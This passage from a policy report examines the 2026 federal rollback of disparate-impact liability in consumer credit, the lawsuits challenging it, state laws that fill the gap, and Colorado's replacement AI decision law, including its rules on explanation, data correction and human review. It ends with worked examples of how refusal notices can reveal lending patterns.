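Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule contradicts the Act, that the bureau's cost analysis was inadequate and that its acting director lacked authority to issue the rule. NCLC notes that the Alliance did not ask for a temporary halt, so the rule took effect on schedule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development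 groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29. NCLC is one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs in that suit.

### The wider retreat and its limits

The credit rule carries out the executive order of April 2025, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. In June, the Justice Department issued its opinion against the EEOC's hiring guidelines, which the EEOC has moved towards withdrawing. The Federal Trade Commission also moved away from disparate-impact liability in August.

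Agencies can stop bringing cases and rewrite their regulations, but they cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Fair Housing Act stands whatever the housing department does with its regulation. Private plaintiffs can sue under both laws. A borrower's protection against disparate impact now depends heavily on what the loan is for.

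| A neutral rule refuses far more people from one group | Federal disparate-impact claim | State claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or home equity loan | Available under the Fair Housing Act | Available in some states |
| Car loan or credit card | Only if a court rejects the bureau's reading of the credit law | Available in some states |

If a bank used the same unjustified criterion to refuse a woman a mortgage and a car loan, she might have a federal claim about only one of the refusals. Even if she persuaded a court that the bureau had misread the credit law, the bank could still have a defense, because the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. The bank would argue that this protection covers everything it did while the 2026 rule was in force.

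State law may fill part of the gap. NCLC counts credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi, though not all cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law can cover it, and in May 2026 Maryland added a ban on policies with discriminatory effects to its housing law. A lender that operates nationally may therefore have to keep testing its rules for unequal effects.

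The industry is challenging some of these state laws too. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the association asked a federal court in September to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices. The association is using the bureau's constitutional argument against a state. If that argument succeeded in a higher court, it could threaten disparate-impact laws that no federal agency can repeal.

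### Colorado's first act and the equal protection challenge

In 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, which required more than notices. Companies that developed or used AI for important decisions had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. A company using such a system generally had to assess its effects every year and report any algorithmic discrimination it discovered to the state's attorney general. The annual assessment suited repeated decisions because it could detect a gap between groups that had opened since the last one, without an applicant having to complain first.

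xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, arguing that it interfered with free speech. The Justice Department supported xAI with an equal protection argument. In its view, a duty to prevent unequal impact forces companies to adjust their systems by race and sex. It also objected that the act exempted some uses of AI intended to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

Colorado could reasonably answer the first point by saying that the act required care, not equal results, much like the reply to the bureau. Pauline Kim's reasoning also implies that a company could correct a model between rounds of decisions without taking anything from anyone. The answer is weaker when no neutral change works and a company feels pressure to add points to one group's scores.

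The exemption was more open to legal challenge after the Supreme Court's ruling on Harvard. But it covered expanding the pool of applicants or customers, which is different from preferring some of them in the final choice. The federal credit rule itself permits lenders to encourage one group to apply.

### The replacement

On May 14, 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It drops both the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exemption, so little in it is open to the Justice Department's argument. The law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027 about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services, with exceptions for some insurers and health-care organisations that other laws regulate.

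| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent unequal effects | Reasonable care, with regular assessments | None |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | The principal reasons, including the AI system's part in them | The decision and the technology's role in it, in plain language, within 30 days |
| Wrong personal data | Right to correct it | Right to correct it |
| Human review | An appeal, where technically feasible | Review and reconsideration, where commercially reasonable |
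| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

A rejected applicant may learn less from the new explanation than from a lender's notice. An employer could write that software ranked her application and that a recruiter relied on the ranking. That would describe the technology's role without explaining her rank. She can ask for more, including the system's name, version and developer and the categories and sources of data it used, but the employer may withhold trade secrets if it tells her so. A lender can use its federal notice to satisfy the Colorado law if the notice contains everything Colorado requires.

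The right to human review is more demanding. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, must look at the relevant evidence available, and must not simply default to the system's output. The last condition addresses a weakness of the European rules on automated decisions, where an employee may approve nearly every automated refusal. The right to correct data doesn't extend to scores or predictions. An applicant can correct the date she started her job, for example, but cannot demand a different estimate of how long she will stay in it.

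The act's definition of "adverse outcome" comes close to individual fairness. It includes a price or other term that is materially worse "compared to terms offered to similarly situated consumers", if the difference is likely to limit someone's access to the service. Suppose two borrowers have the same income, debts and repayment record, but a lender offers one a rate of 9% and the other 14%, and the second borrower effectively can't afford the loan at that rate. The second borrower should receive an explanation and a chance for human review.

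The act does not say what makes two consumers similarly situated. The lender must judge that before it sends any notice, and the second borrower cannot see what anyone else paid. The deciding firm alone therefore chooses the similarity measure, which Dwork and colleagues wanted to avoid. The comparison triggers only a notice and the rights that come with it, and does not require the lender to offer both borrowers the same rate.

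Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation can be fixed, the company generally has 60 days to fix it before the attorney general may sue. This rule expires in 2030. People can still bring claims under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and using an automated system is not a defence. In those cases, courts must divide fault between the company that built the system and the one that used it. A contract may not make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

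The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, the day the act takes effect. The rules must clarify what an explanation has to contain and how correction and human review should work. They may also define when a system "materially influences" a decision, which determines whether the act applies. The legislature required public comment and at least one hearing on the rules.

### What notices can reveal about a pattern

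A notice covers one decision about one person. Finding out whether a lender treats groups differently requires combining many notices, and even a large collection can mislead. Suppose a consumer organisation gathers every refusal notice a lender sent in a year, 100 to people in group A and 200 to people in group B. If 1,000 people from A and 2,000 from B applied, the lender refused 10% of each group. If 1,000 people from each group applied, it refused 10% of A and 20% of B. The notices are the same in both cases because successful applicants don't receive them.

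But the reasons become very informative once the number of applicants is known. Suppose 1,000 people from each group applied and each notice gives one main reason.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused because of a recent move | 20 | 120 |
| Refused for other reasons | 80 | 80 |
| All refusals | 100 | 200 |

The whole gap comes from one criterion, whether the applicant moved recently. None of the 120 people in group B could have discovered this from her own letter, which accurately cited her recent move and left her no error to correct. Together, the letters reveal the particular practice that a disparate-impact plaintiff must challenge. The lender might have to justify counting recent moves if these were mortgages, but if they were car loans, the same evidence might no longer support a claim under federal law.

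The result also depends on how the lender picks its reasons. In the earlier specimen, a recent move tied for the most important reason by one measure and for the least important by the other. If the lender switched measures, many of the 120 notices might list card balances instead, and the gap would seem to have a different cause even though no decision had changed.

Notices do not record the recipient's race either. Mortgage lenders report applicants' race to the government, but Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about it for other consumer loans. Some lenders estimate the racial makeup of their applicants from other information, and during the rulemaking they asked the CFPB to confirm that they could continue. The CFPB declined to add that guidance to the regulation. A separate law requires lenders to collect data on small-business loan applications, but under the CFPB's revised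 rule they do not have to comply until January 2028.

Two people are enough to prove individual unfairness, but one of them normally has to be someone the lender accepted. Two refused applicants who compare letters can't show that the lender approved someone just like them. If the letters give the same reason, that suggests consistency, and if the reasons differ, the applicants' finances may differ too.

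Colorado's law lets applicants ask which system and version a company used, information that a federal credit notice lacks. They can use the answers to connect decisions made by different companies or at different times. Someone in Derek Mobley's position could ask each employer that rejected him with the help of such a system and learn how many had used the same product, which would help resolve one of the main disputes in his case. A version number could also show that a refusal in June came from a different model than one in January, though not whether the new model was harsher.

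The attorney general is better placed than any applicant to find a pattern, because companies must keep compliance records for at least three years. But the act does not require those records to include approval rates by race or sex, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of one full-time employee. From 2028 the attorney general must report annually on the number of enforcement actions and the number of companies given time to correct violations, but does not have to report whom the systems refused.
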